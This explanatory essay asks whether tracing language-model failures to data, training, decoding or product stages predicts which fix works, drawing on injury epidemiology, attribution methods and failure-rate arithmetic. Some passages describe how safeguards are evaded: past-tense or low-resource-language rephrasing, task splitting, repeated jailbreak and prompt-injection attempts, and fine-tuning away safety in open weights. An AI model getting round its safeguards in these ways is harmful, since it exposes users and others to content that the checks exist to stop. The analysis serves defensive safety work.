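# Does tracing an AI failure to its origin predict which intervention fixes it?

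## How language models are made and where failures are said to start

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a very large collection of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots, coding assistants and many search tools run on such models.

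Common failures of language models have standard names. Memorisation is storing training text so closely that the model can reproduce it, including private or copyrighted text. Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or portrays groups of people. Toxicity is language that insults, threatens or demeans. Hallucination is fluently stating something false, such as citing an article that does not exist. Misuse is deliberately using a working model to do harm, for instance to write a scam.

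Developers often hear that they should deal with a language model's failure where it starts. It could start in the data, the training objective, the decoding step or the product.

### From collected text to a product

The public knows little about how the most advanced models are made, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The best example is therefore Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training text, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

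The data stage began with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team removed spam, highly repetitive documents and documents without English text, which left 38.7 billion documents. Deleting exact copies reduced these to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies reduced them to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed passages that recurred across the collection and left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the text by topic and quality, discarded much of the worst and repeated some of the best up to seven times. It also filtered a separate collection of academic PDFs for personal information. This is the kind of data filtering that matters for safety, in which developers remove selected text before the model trains on it. The rule depended on the type of document, so a conference paper that gave a name and an employer could stay, but a bank statement that gave the same two facts was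 removed. The filter removed 4.9 per cent of the documents that had passed the earlier steps.

The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, it is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, which is a word or part of a word. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This objective doesn't measure truth or decency, so a model scores as well for accurately predicting a false sentence as for accurately predicting a true one. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used demonstrations of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program could check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training text at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the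 pretraining text.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Between the two phases, the Olmo 3 team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, in which they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A behavior that seems to come from post-training may therefore have begun earlier.

A trained model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and decoding uses those scores to choose a token. The standard formula gives a token with score z a probability of exp(z/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the split becomes roughly 0.94 to 0.06 at 0.5 and 0.67 to 0.33 at 2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the tokens to pieces of a line at which the decoder throws a dart. Temperature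 resizes the pieces, truncation deletes the smallest ones and stretches the rest to fill the gap, and greedy decoding takes the largest piece without throwing the dart. A decoder can also follow a grammar, which means it considers only tokens that keep the output valid in some format, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains.

These settings can cause a failure without any change to the weights. Default temperatures are usually between 0.6 and 1.0. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compared thirteen models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3. At 1.3, six of them, including the smaller Olmo 3, lost between 17 and 38 points of accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The drop came from responses that ran on until the cut-off or never reached an answer, not from a larger share of wrong answers.

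The last stage is building the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A shop that built a customer-service assistant on Olmo 3 would likewise write standing instructions for it and connect it to the order records. The shop might also add a deployment filter, which runs alongside the finished model and checks its inputs or outputs.

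Each stage offers its own ways to intervene:

| Stage | What developers can change there |
|---|---|
| Data | Filter documents, delete duplicates, alter the mix of sources, rewrite text or add new text |
| Objective | Train on demonstrations, preferences, rewards or known attacks; limit the influence of any single example; unlearn selected knowledge |
| Decoding | Lower the temperature, truncate unlikely tokens, impose a grammar |
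| Product | Filter inputs and outputs, edit the user's prompt, monitor use, restrict an agent's access, require human approval |

Unlearning here means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or behaviour. Upstream means earlier in the sequence from data to product, and downstream means later.

The stages differ greatly in how long they take to redo. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning version, and about 47 of those went on pretraining and the phases attached to it. A developer who finds a fault in the pretraining text and wants to start again without it has to repeat most of that work, whereas a new sampling temperature takes effect at the next request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that work on pretraining data gives strong control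 over what a model can do and tends to do, but that the experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

### The fix-at-source assumption

People usually trace each failure to a particular stage. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalogue of harms, attributes toxic, biased and private output to the training data, because a model that imitates its corpus gives high probability to whatever the corpus contains. It attributes false output to the way models learn, since it is easier to build a model that mirrors associations in language than one that represents whether a statement is true. It attributes misuse to the person who applies the model. It traces leaks of private information to both the corpus, from which the information should have been removed, and the training method, since a more robust method would have kept the model from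 revealing it.

As a working definition, the origin of a failure is the stage, or the specific item within a stage, whose absence would have prevented the failure. A failure can have more than one origin. The collapse that La Rosa measured goes away at a temperature of 0.7, which suggests that decoding is one origin. But Hermes-3, which differs from Llama-3.1-8B only in its post-training, lost 19 points while Llama-3.1-8B lost 38, so training also contributes to the collapse.

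The fix-at-source assumption, in its strong form, is that intervening at the stage where a failure originates works better than intervening anywhere else. A weaker form holds only that knowing the origin narrows the choice of interventions, even if the best one is at another stage. One well-documented case in which a downstream intervention works better counts against the strong form. The same case is consistent with the weaker form as long as knowing the origin helped someone choose that intervention or rule out others.

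The strong form of the claim has long had supporters in fairness research. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, endorse the search for interventions that address a problem's "root cause, as opposed to its symptoms". They argue that intervening in the wrong place can require a trade-off between fairness and accuracy that intervening in a better place would avoid. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about generative models. They criticise the habit of training on barely curated data and then asking how to fine-tune the bad behaviour away, which they compare to film crews leaving mistakes to be "fixed in post". When the image generator DALL-E 2 answered prompts such as "CEO" mostly with white men, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. When Google Photos labelled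 Black people as apes, Google spent years on remedies and eventually switched off the recognition of primates.

In both stories, a patch leaves the cause of the failure in place. Neither story includes an upstream repair for comparison, so they do not show that one would have worked. Biderman and colleagues mainly argue for research into how behaviours form during training, so that developers could predict them and intervene before they become established. They say such prediction is still rare.

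*Safety Pretraining* (2025) argues that safety "cannot be bolted on; it must be built in." But models trained only on safe text were still brittle when given harmful prompts. The more robust gains came from adding rewritten versions of unsafe text, examples of refusal, and moral instruction. Intervening at the stage where a problem starts is therefore a separate proposal from removing its cause, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

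The 2021 catalogue defends only the weak form of the claim that a failure's origin predicts which intervention fixes it. It says that points of origin can be "a partial guide" to mitigation, and that a downstream solution can be more tractable than one at the origin.

### Why the source of a harm should matter

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the clearest argument that the origin of a failure affects which repair works. It describes two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more cases among women. She suspects that the training data included too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more of their records and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker trains a model to rate job applicants from their résumés, using scores that people gave earlier candidates, and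 it rates women lower than men. He also adds many more examples of women, but the model does not improve, because the human scores it learns from favour men, including the scores on the added résumés.

Suresh and Guttag generalise this by writing the process as a chain of functions. A population has true characteristics and true outcomes. A sampling function picks the people who enter the data set. Measurement functions replace the true quantities with ones someone can record, such as arrests in place of crimes. Learning produces a function that predicts recorded outcomes from recorded characteristics. Evaluation scores that function, and a final function represents what people and institutions do with the predictions.

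Harm can enter at seven points as a model is built and used. Historical bias exists in the world itself, so even perfect sampling and measurement would yield a harmful model, such as word representations that tie "nurse" to women. Representation bias comes from the choice of population or from the sampling. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, about 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and 2.1 per cent from India. Measurement bias comes from poor proxies, such as using arrests to measure crime where the police patrol some communities more heavily than others. Aggregation bias arises when one model serves groups that need different ones. For example, a general tool for social media may read a local rapper's lyrics as a threat. Learning bias arises when the training objective widens a gap already present in the data, as training for privacy does when it weakens the influence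 of rare examples. Evaluation bias comes from an unrepresentative test, and deployment bias comes from using a model for a purpose it wasn't designed for, as when courts use a score meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

The functions explain the two colleagues' results. Adding records of women repaired the sampling, which was at fault in the heart-attack model but not in the résumé model. More generally, Suresh and Guttag write that collecting more data will "likely be ineffective" against measurement bias or historical bias if the new data goes through the same process as the old. They also write that choosing different features or labels or changing the objective "may be misguided" as a response to representation bias, and that forcing a model to make predictions independently of group membership will probably not fix aggregation bias.

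However, they suggest that a problem can sometimes be reduced by intervening somewhere other than its source. Deliberately over-sampling some groups might offset historical bias, although sampling did not cause it. A more balanced sample could also help with learning bias, and an interpretable model might reduce the harm done by careless use. They decline to give a table or checklist of remedies because it would imply that the solutions were complete and applied everywhere.

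The two examples come from an invented scenario, so they show how a repair can miss its cause but not how often that happens. Measurements on real classifiers, which bear on the unequal treatment of groups, are needed to answer that. Both faults also belong to the same stage. A developer who knew only that the problem was "in the data" would have collected more data in both cases, as the colleagues did. Choosing the right repair required knowing more specifically what was wrong with the data. The man with the résumés could not tell his case from hers until the repair failed, so in his case the repair informed the diagnosis.

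The framework has to be adapted to fit language models. In pretraining, the next token serves as the label, so there is no separate human score to distort. Human judgement enters in post-training, when people write demonstrations or choose between answers. A sampling fault and a labelling fault, which appear together in the résumé example, can therefore enter a language model at different stages of training, months apart.

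Finding the source of a failure is hard in practice. Black and colleagues gave 37 students, all with at least one earlier course in machine learning, a lecture of about 45 minutes on how choices at each stage lead to harm. The students then had half an hour to name a harm in a field such as lending or child welfare, its likely source and a remedy. They had trouble connecting harms to sources and sources to remedies. The child-welfare group blamed a disparity against Black families on a form that offered only three racial categories, though no plausible mechanism connects the two, and proposed selecting training examples at random. Others gave vague answers such as "biased data" for the source and "more comprehensive data" for the remedy. This was one short classroom exercise, and nobody worked on a real system, but Black and colleagues say it matches their experience with practitioners. If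 so, even if a failure's origin does predict which intervention fixes it, that would be little help to a developer without tools for finding origins.

### What counts as a fix

Comparing repairs at different stages requires a standard that applies to all of them. A fix must meet four conditions: the failure becomes rarer on the test that first exposed it, it stays rare in new contexts, it stays rare when someone tries to bring it back, and the model loses little of the behaviour that people want from it.

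The first condition is the easiest to meet and the least informative. OpenAI's hidden prompt words met it because the pictures became more varied. Many more repairs fail the second condition. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which safety training failed when users phrased a request in the past tense or in a language with little training text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can also get around safeguards by splitting a harmful task into steps that look harmless.

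The third condition needs a measure of degree. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) observes that enough harmful training will break any small model whose weights are public, so it records the first point in training at which the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests reaches a set threshold. A model that reaches the threshold later is more tamper resistant. How much tamper resistance matters depends on who holds the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the deployment filter, so a filter that works well behind a company's own interface offers no protection once the model is downloaded.

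For the fourth condition, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost as the usefulness that a model loses on harmless requests because of its safety training. It compares the model with a version without this training, so that a weakness the model would have anyway, such as in a particular language, is not attributed to safety training. Because losses can also appear where nobody thought to look, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after a change across a broad range of prompts, then tests each suspected difference on held-out prompts.

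*Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a study of a safety method built into pretraining, comes close to checking all four conditions together. It measured safety under attack at the time of use and again after further fine-tuning. It also ran six benchmarks of knowledge and language understanding and tested whether the model refused harmless requests. General ability stayed close to that of the baseline model. However, the further fine-tuning used harmless data, so it tested whether the safeguard would wear off by accident, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attempt to remove it.

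## When the cause of a harm is also the best place to stop it

Safety researchers argued about this question for road accidents decades before language models existed. Accident prevention traditionally meant finding whatever had started a crash, usually something a driver did, and trying to change it. Baker and Haddon (1974) rejected that way of choosing a remedy in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*. Susan Baker was a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and William Haddon was a physician at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

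They accepted that some causes of crashes matter more than others. Among drivers killed in crashes they had apparently started, between half and three quarters had been drinking. But they argued that countermeasures should be chosen by how far each would reduce deaths and injuries, not by how important a contributing factor is. An airbag or a well-designed guardrail does nothing about what started a crash, but it can save a life when the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, and also when a tyre bursts, the brakes fail or the road is icy.

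Baker and Haddon divided the course of an injury into the time before the harmful event, the event itself and the time after it, and they used polio as a parallel. Before there was a vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools and crowds to try to avoid exposure to the virus. Vaccinated children can still be exposed, but the vaccine stops the virus from paralysing them. Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, pointed out that vaccination acts later in the causal sequence than closing the pools. Vaccination is nonetheless more effective, and it does not require anyone to keep changing how children behave.

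Haddon also listed ten general strategies against hazards of any kind. Two of them limit how much of the hazard comes into being, such as by not producing plutonium or by mining less asbestos. The other eight apply to a hazard that already exists. They hold it back, slow its release, keep people away from it, put a barrier in between, change its properties, make people more resistant, limit the damage, or repair it. He wrote that this analysis focuses on the available ways to reduce harm, not on causation. Pasteurisation protects people who drink milk even if nobody knows which germs were in it, and insulation on a wire protects people whatever led them to touch it. He added that the list was an aid to thought, not a formula for particular cases.

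Haddon's approach rests on a discovery about what causes injuries, which the psychologist James Gibson published in 1961 and Haddon reached independently a few months later: most injuries happen because energy reaches the body in amounts or at rates that it cannot tolerate. Drunkenness, ice and burst tyres all hurt people through the same transfer of mechanical energy, so an airbag that cushions the transfer helps against all of them. Haddon needed to find the point that every route to injury passes through, which is rarely where any one of them begins. In a language model, the finished text is such a point. A deployment filter can check it before the user sees it, whether the fault began in the data, the objective or the decoding.

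### Inherited short sight and eyeglasses

Economists had a similar argument about genes. In May 1977 *The Times* of London reported that a study of more than two thousand pairs of twins had attributed a very large role in earnings to genes. The psychologist Hans Eysenck told the newspaper that a royal commission then studying the distribution of income could stop work. The economist Arthur Goldberger answered in 1979 that if genes turned out to explain most of the variation in eyesight, "the Royal Commission on the Distribution of Eyeglasses might as well pack up". Manski (2010), in *Genes, Eyeglasses, and Social Policy*, reprints the passage and explains its logic.

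Heritability researchers write a person's outcome as y = g + e, where g is genetic factors and e is environmental ones. If the two are uncorrelated, heritability is the variance of g divided by the variance of y. It is zero in a population of clones living in different environments, and one in a population of genetically different people who share the same environment. Neither value measures what would happen if somebody changed the environment. Manski supposes that a single gene variant causes all short sight and that nobody owns glasses. The heritability of good sight, counting any help from glasses, is then one. Glasses would still correct everybody's sight, but nobody could learn this from data collected in a world without them.

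Similarly, a developer might learn that most of a model's toxic output comes from its training data. That finding describes the system without the filter the developer is considering, so it gives no reason to expect the filter to fail.

Collins objects in *The use of heritability in policy development* that heritability can still help a government compare other responses, such as preventing the loss of sight, which might prove cheaper or more effective than glasses. The objection is stronger for origins, because a heritability estimate divides up existing variation, whereas calling something the origin of a failure means claiming that the failure would not have happened without it. Knowing the origin therefore tells a developer something about the effect of removing it, but much less about other interventions.

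Knowing the origin of a harm sometimes helps identify a remedy that leaves the origin unchanged. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body cannot properly break down one component of protein, and the build-up damages the brain. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) notes that a suitable diet prevents the intellectual disability, although many people consider the disorder purely genetic. Doctors know what to take out of the diet because they know what the faulty gene does. This fits the weak form of the fix-at-source assumption but contradicts the strong form.

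### Five conditions for removing a failure at its origin

Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the case would not have occurred, or would have occurred later, with other conditions held fixed. The working definition of an origin has the same shape. Both concern a particular event that has already happened. A repair has to change what happens from now on, across many events, and so the step from one to the other needs further premises. Removing an origin removes the failure, at an acceptable price, if:

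1. the trace is causally right, so that the suspected origin really did produce the failure;
2. no other route produces the same failure;
3. someone can still undo the origin's effect;
4. removing it does not also remove something that people want;
5. nothing later brings it back.

A trace can be wrong even when the association behind it is real. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over why women who took oestrogen after the menopause had a much higher rate of cancer of the womb lining. Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that were already there. Had they been right, stopping the treatment would have left the cancers in place and only delayed their discovery. Their theory predicted that the risk would be greatest among women who had taken oestrogen for a short time. But recent use was as strongly associated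 with cancer in long-term users as in short-term ones, which ruled the theory out for all but a small fraction of cases. The developer in Suresh and Guttag's imagined résumé example made a similar mistake by taking a real shortage of women in the records for the cause.

The hardest requirement to meet is probably that the harm has no other route. Rothman and Greenland describe disease as the result of several possible mechanisms, each of which needs all of its components. Similarly, a lamp lights only if the switch is on and the power, wiring and bulb are all working, although people tend to think of the switch as the cause. Blocking one component stops every mechanism that needs it, so a doctor can prevent many cases without knowing the other components. Mechanisms that don't need that component can still cause the disease, so removing it ends the disease only if every mechanism needs it.

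For the same reason, it can be meaningless to ask what share of a failure belongs to each stage. Rothman and Greenland give a hypothetical table of head and neck cancer in which the yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, giving up smoking would prevent 9 cases in 12, or 75 per cent, and giving up alcohol would prevent 8, or 67 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases need both causes, and either change would prevent them. If a model's insults depend on both its training text and a high sampling temperature, a developer could likewise correctly attribute most of them to the data and most of them to decoding.

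Whether anyone can still undo the effect depends on when they find the cause. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury permanently upsets a person's balance, and many years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. Without the injury, the person might not have fallen. By that winter nobody can undo the injury, but somebody can still put up a handrail. Training text also has a lasting effect. Deleting a document from the collection doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to retrain without the document or try to make the model unlearn its effect, which differs from never having trained on it.

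A ban on cars would end car crashes, but it would also end the benefits of driving. This conflict is less obvious when the same text teaches a model both useful and harmful things, which is the difficulty with filtering out dangerous knowledge. The comparison should also include the risks of replacing the text.

Finally, the cause of a harm can return after a developer removes it. Material on a subject that was filtered out of the pretraining text may come back through post-training examples, a user's prompt, or a search tool attached to the product. If the weights are public, anyone with the missing documents can train the model on them.

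If all five conditions are met, removal will work, but they don't show that it works better than every repair elsewhere, which the strong form of the fix-at-source assumption requires. Removal can still be well worth doing when some of the conditions fail, though how much it achieves then depends on the numbers in each case.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model sometimes insults its users, and that the fault can arise in three independent ways. Something in the training data produces an insult in 6 per cent of responses, something in post-training does so in 3 per cent, and a poor decoding setting does so in 1 per cent. A response is acceptable only if it escapes all three. The chance of that is 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.903, so 9.7 per cent of responses fail. (The total is a little under 10 per cent because a few responses fail in more than one way.)

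A developer who traces the failures will find that the data route causes the most. Removing that route completely leaves a failure rate of 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or 4.0 per cent. Another developer ignores the causes and installs a filter that catches 90 per cent of insults from any source, which leaves a rate of about 1.0 per cent.

| Intervention | Responses that still fail |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7% |
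| Remove the data route | 4.0% |
| Add a filter that catches 90% | 1.0% |
| Do both | 0.4% |

Removing the data route prevents about 59 per cent of the failures, so a filter does better if it catches more than that. If the data were the only route, removal would prevent every failure and no filter could do better.

These figures assume that the upstream repair is complete and has no side effects, which favors the repair. They also assume that the filter runs on every response and never blocks a good one, which favors the filter. Finally, they assume that the three routes do not interact, unlike smoking and alcohol in the cancer table, and that the filter catches insults from every route equally well, which real filters may not do.

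Relaxing that last assumption changes which repair is worth making. A filter might catch 95 per cent of the insults that come from the data or from decoding, but only 20 per cent of those that come from post-training, perhaps because they are politely worded. With this filter alone, about 2.7 per cent of responses fail. Removing the data route as well lowers the rate only to 2.4 per cent, because the filter already catches nearly all the insults from that route. Removing the post-training route instead lowers it to 0.35 per cent. The post-training route is therefore the better one to repair next, even though the data route starts twice as many failures.

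The bottom row of the table has a similar weakness. Security engineers call the use of several safeguards defence in depth, and their standard practice is to multiply the failures that survive one safeguard by the share that another lets through. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the probability that an attack gets past all the safeguards is the product of their miss rates, provided that the safeguards fail independently.

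Separately written programs often do not fail independently. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in code from twelve AI models across 224 problems. Having five implementations vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

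These experiments concern program code, but the same problem could arise with insults. A developer might use one classifier both to remove toxic documents from the training data and to check the model's output. Insults that the classifier misses in the data will then get through the output filter too, and the combined failure rate will be higher than 0.4 per cent. This is a reason to build the two safeguards differently but still use both, because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues, no single technique yet guarantees a sufficiently high level of safety.

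### Repeated attempts

The failure rates so far are averages over ordinary use, but a determined user can keep trying. Suppose this user can make the model produce the forbidden output every time, so the 90 per cent filter is the only obstacle. Each attempt then has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter stops all of twenty attempts is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the user has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the user's chance of success over twenty attempts below 5 per cent, the filter would have to catch about 99.7 per cent of attempts.

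Tests on real systems show the same steep rise. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 7 per cent with one attempt and 75 per cent with twenty.

Assuming that attempts are independent seems to overstate the danger, though. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older model from Anthropic, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a very strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time with ten and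 99 per cent with a hundred. The gap is probably because some targets are much easier than others, so early attempts succeed against the easy ones and later attempts are mostly against the hard ones. In the extreme case, if a filter always misses the same tenth of requests and always catches the rest, repeating a blocked request word for word never works, and the user has to rephrase it. But attackers who learn from each refusal can do better than independence predicts.

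Retries favour repair at the source only if the repair removes every route to the failure, because twenty attempts then achieve no more than one. If other routes remain, a persistent user can look for them, and the upstream repair does not stop that search. In the worked example, repetition does not favour the partial repair even for ordinary users who mean no harm. A user who asks for twenty responses has a 56 per cent chance of receiving at least one insult after the developer removes the data route, compared with 18 per cent with the filter alone.

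### The case for repair at the source

Workplace safety has a long-standing rule that favours controlling a hazard at its source. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency, ranks the ways to protect workers. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, rules and training, and finally protective equipment. If a factory stops using a toxic chemical, its workers can't be exposed to it there. A respirator protects only the people who wear it, and only when they use it correctly and consistently. Respirators can also look cheap at first but become expensive over the years, because each worker needs one every day.

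For language models, this is the best argument for the fix-at-source assumption. One repair to the data or the training protects every later use of the model, in every product and copy. A deployment filter has to be present and working each time, which the worked example assumed it was. If the filter runs on only a fraction f of uses, the average failure rate is 9.7 per cent × (1 − 0.9f), and removing the data route does better once f drops below about two thirds. A company that serves its model only through its own website can keep f close to one, but when a model's weights are public, f depends on whether the people running it choose to install the filter.

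Baker and Haddon would have accepted much of this. They preferred what they called passive protection, which works without the cooperation of the person at risk, and they had evidence for it. A television campaign to promote seat belts, which would have cost about seven million dollars to run nationally, had no effect on seat-belt use in the community where researchers tested it. Warning buzzers in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, and most drivers had found ways around them. Even in cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, only about half the drivers were wearing them, compared with a quarter in other cars.

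The airbag is passive too, but it acts after the crash has begun. The CDC gives a similar reason for its ranking, which is that the higher controls are more effective because they work without much human interaction. So the two schools agree that protection should not depend on people remembering to do something, and acting at the source is one way to achieve that. A deployment filter is passive for the user, but the operator has to install it, keep it running and update it. Safety training in the weights requires less of both, even when the failure it suppresses began in the data.

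The CDC also says that elimination can be hard to introduce into an existing process but may be the simplest and cheapest option while the process is still being designed. A developer choosing the text for a new model can easily leave out a harmful source. Making the same change to a finished model may require repeating pretraining. The CDC requires employers to supply protective equipment while better controls are being developed. Similarly, a developer can filter the current model's output now and correct the data before training the next one.

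## How failures are traced, and whether the trace predicts the repair

A developer who wants to correct the data before training the next model has to know which data to correct. Olmo 3's pretraining text ran to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in search of the passage that caused a mistake. Researchers therefore use attribution, meaning any method that traces a model's behaviour to training examples or to parts of the network. They can check an attribution directly with an ablation, in which they remove the suspected cause, usually by retraining without it, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

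### Estimating the effect of one training example

The simplest question about a training example is what the model would do if the developer had left it out. Answering it directly takes a whole training run for each example. Influence functions estimate the answer from one trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a query q as

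I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) has one entry for each weight in the model, showing how the loss on z would change if that weight rose slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the finished weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how z moves the weights. The same gradient produces a large movement in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and a small one where it rises steeply. The score is calculated by multiplying this movement by the query's gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A large positive score means that leaving z out of training would make the answer in the query less likely.

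For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which it predicts for every example, and its loss on an example is half the squared distance between the weight and the example. If the training data is 100 numbers with an average of 3, the best weight is 3, and H is 1. For a query of 5 and a training example of 6, the gradients are −2 and −3, so the influence is 6. The training example is a hundredth of the data, so the formula predicts that leaving it out will raise the loss on the query by 0.06. Retraining without it raises the loss by 0.061. With only three training numbers, 1, 2 and 6, the formula predicts that leaving out the 6 will raise the loss by 2, but the actual rise is 4.1, because removing a third of the data is too large a change for the formula to approximate well.

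The formula assumes that training has reached the exact bottom of a valley in the loss. Developers of real language models usually stop earlier, and the loss often has directions that are flat or curve downwards. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the standard corrections for these problems move the formula away from the leave-one-out question. That question is an awkward target anyway, because the answer depends heavily on chance differences between training runs and can miss the effect of a group. If fifty documents state the same falsehood, leaving out any one of them may change almost nothing, even though together they cause the failure.

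The Hessian is also enormous, with a row and a column for every weight, so practical methods approximate it and compress the gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used such methods to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters. Computation is therefore becoming less of an obstacle than accuracy.

Influence methods can disagree even when their scores are exact, because they measure the effects of different interventions. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated influence exactly for a simple classifier of clothing pictures. Deleting an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the same examples. The ranking from a single extra training step was almost unrelated to the ranking from the inverse Hessian. A developer who plans to delete data therefore needs a score that estimates the effect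 of deletion, since even an exact score for another change is weak evidence of what deletion would do.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on language models small enough to train many times. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same collection with the sentences that had some property, such as a grammatical construction, removed. When only the first model learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so good influence scores should rank those sentences highest.

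The results varied greatly. For the construction in "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences were examples of it. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent were, whereas a plain search for matching words scored 100 per cent. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to a boy. For facts about the world, at most 35 per cent of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and in the models trained on Wikipedia about two thirds mentioned only one.

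The same experiment shows how hard it can be to remove a fact, even without relying on a score. Sindlinger and colleagues took out every Wikipedia sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact the model knew, as well as sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half was very common. Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The model trained without these sentences failed on 261 of the about 660 facts that the full model had known. For most of these facts, it evidently had another way to reach the answer, even without the sentences that are their obvious origin. The search will have missed some alternative names, and earlier work suggests that models also guess from related facts and from which answers are common.

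Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that scores often miss the right documents when many documents state the same fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, which it could not have learned from any other text, and varied the number of documents that stated each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90 per cent of the right documents. With fifty, it recovered fewer than 10 per cent. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

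Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains a factor of 1 − p. A token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore has a hundredth of the effect it would have without that factor, even if it is the word that states the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the remaining effect. They switched to a loss without the factor, −log[p/(1 − p)], and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, a simple method then recovered 100 per cent of the correct documents, up from 1 per cent.

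The improvement also held in a removal test on a separate collection of facts. Deleting the documents with the highest original scores and retraining reduced accuracy on the facts by 8 per cent for TRAK and 30 per cent for EK-FAC. With the improved scores, the reductions were 40 and 46 per cent. TRAK's original scores had picked the wrong documents, so someone who had seen only that first result might have wrongly concluded that removing data does little.

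Removing training examples has worked less well for unwanted behaviour than for single facts. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on bad career advice. About 45 per cent of its answers to a set of mostly unrelated questions were then harmful. Removing a random fifth of the advice made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent, so the scores did identify examples that mattered more. But a random 5 per cent of the advice produced as much misbehaviour as the full set, so the model could still learn the behaviour after the highest-scoring fifth was removed. Scores from one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data.

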